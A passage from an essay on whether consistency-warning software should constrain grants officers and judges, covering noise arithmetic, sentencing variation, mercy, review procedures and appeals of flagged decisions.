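Suppose the right grant for a certain kind of case is €500, but officers award €400 on average, with a standard deviation of €100. The mean squared error is 100² + 100² = 20,000. If every officer moves halfway towards the average, the error falls to 100² + 50² = 12,500. But an officer who had been awarding the right €500 now awards €450, so her applicants get less than they should even though the office as a whole is more accurate.

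Consistency also has a benefit that doesn't depend on there being a right amount. Sixth Tone's *Ordering the Courts* argues that checking precedents helps people predict what a court will do and plan accordingly. If the hardship fund decided consistently, an applicant could similarly judge whether the form was worth an afternoon.

Wu (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界* ("The Limits of Sentencing Discretion"), analysed nearly 50,000 criminal judgments from Beijing and found that differences between judges explained 5% to 11% of the variation in sentences. If those are shares of the variance, as is usual, the spread between judges was about a fifth to a third as wide as the spread of all sentences (√0.05 ≈ 0.22 and √0.11 ≈ 0.33). Most judges stayed close to the collective norm. Wu proposes respecting their discretion and examining the few who depart significantly from the norm, especially those who do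 so for several types of crime.

This would produce fewer warnings than checking every judgment, but it can't detect a bias that most judges share, and it might flag a judge who doesn't share it.

Defenders of discretion argue that good judgment sometimes means departing from the usual pattern. A judge or grants officer may know something the database leaves out, such as a landlord's promise to write off the arrears. Luo worries that Chinese courts force unusual cases into standard templates.

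Departures also help people learn. Fan argues that judges have a duty to follow past decisions but must also work out what the law is for, so they can't simply copy earlier results. He distinguishes the coherence that comes from such reasoning from uniformity produced by monitoring and appraisals. A warning system based on past averages could slow this learning down. Suppose 900 past sentences for an offence average 24 months, and the software warns about anything below 18. Judges come to believe that 12 months is right, but give 18 to avoid a warning. After another 100 cases, the average is still 23.4 months:

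(900 × 24 + 100 × 18) ÷ 1,000 = 23.4

If the software keeps the same six-month margin, it will now warn about sentences below 17.4 months. All the judges agree that the old sentences were too long, yet the record shows hardly any change and no warnings.

Mercy is harder to defend on these grounds. Imagine that an applicant understates his income, admits it when the officer asks, and gets a grant anyway because she can see he was terrified of eviction. A colleague refuses someone who did the same. A public fund owes people some account of why it forgave one applicant and not another, even if nobody is entitled to mercy. A private donor may not owe that. Taking the grant away from the first applicant would do nothing for the second, so if a warning leads the office to reconsider either decision, it should be the refusal.

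Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein accept that some ways of reducing noise, meaning unwanted variation in judgments, cost too much or leave too little room for values to change and for people to be treated as individuals. The dispute is therefore mostly about which variation is unwanted. Software can find two cases that look alike and ended differently, but it can't determine whether that difference is unwanted by counting how often people chose each outcome.

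### Making refusal a real option

The officer's authority is safer if she records her own choice before she sees a warning. She then has a considered view to compare with the message, and the fund can see how often warnings change her mind. This may also protect her from blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up by Bernstein's team, 282 people read about another radiologist who had missed something an AI found. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the scan was reviewed once, compared with 53% when the radiologist reviewed it twice, first without the AI and then with it. The patient was no better off in the second version, so some of that protection comes from looking careful. But judging first makes it harder for people to change their minds because they have already committed themselves.

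Leaving the final decision with a person won't help much if refusing a warning still causes her more trouble than accepting it. The fund has to count everything that follows her choice, including meetings, requests for reasons and effects on her appraisal. Even a random check can be uneven. If she keeps 90 awards and changes 10, a colleague who reads five of each will read 50% of the changed awards but only about 6% of those she kept. Reading one in ten of each group would make a review equally likely whatever she decides. The fund should also bar managers from using her refusal rate in appraisals, because the other safeguards will do little if she expects refusals to damage her career.

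Once the person has rejected a warning, the system should not repeat it unless it has new facts. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude may similarly voice its own disagreements but should not undermine appropriate human oversight.

Colleagues should judge her reasons, because she could learn to write whatever satisfies the software. China's meetings of specialist judges are a useful model in one respect, since members take part as equals whatever their rank. The fund could copy that without requiring her to report to a manager when she disagrees with the majority. The EDPS describes two ways to get a second opinion. A colleague can review her decision afterwards, which suits decisions that leave time for reflection. Alternatively, a colleague can judge the case without knowing what she chose, so that her answer doesn't influence theirs. This second method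 is better when an award is large or the reviewers often disagree. Neither method helps if the whole office shares her bias.

An appeal lets applicants challenge a bias that the whole office shares. It limits the officer's power, but it also weakens the case for making her get approval in advance, because the appeal can correct a bad decision later. Luo argues that appeals in China are losing their meaning because decisions seem to carry the authority of an algorithm. To avoid this, the people hearing an appeal should reach a provisional view before they learn whether the software issued a warning. When they see the warning, they should also see the officer's reason for rejecting it and how often similar warnings have been wrong. The mock jurors were less harsh when they had that kind of information, and an appeal panel might be too.

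The officer also needs a way to contest the warning itself. If she rejects a warning, her award decision stands, but the comparison behind the warning stays in the system and may produce the same one next month. She might object that the software took a family's rent from an old tenancy agreement, which a clerk can check in minutes. Or she might object that it shouldn't treat two applicants as alike just because they have the same number of children, which is a question for the committee that oversees the fund. The award should go ahead while the committee decides. If she is right, the fund should correct the comparison for everyone and look for awards that other officers changed because of it, since the applicants who lost those grants have no way of finding out.
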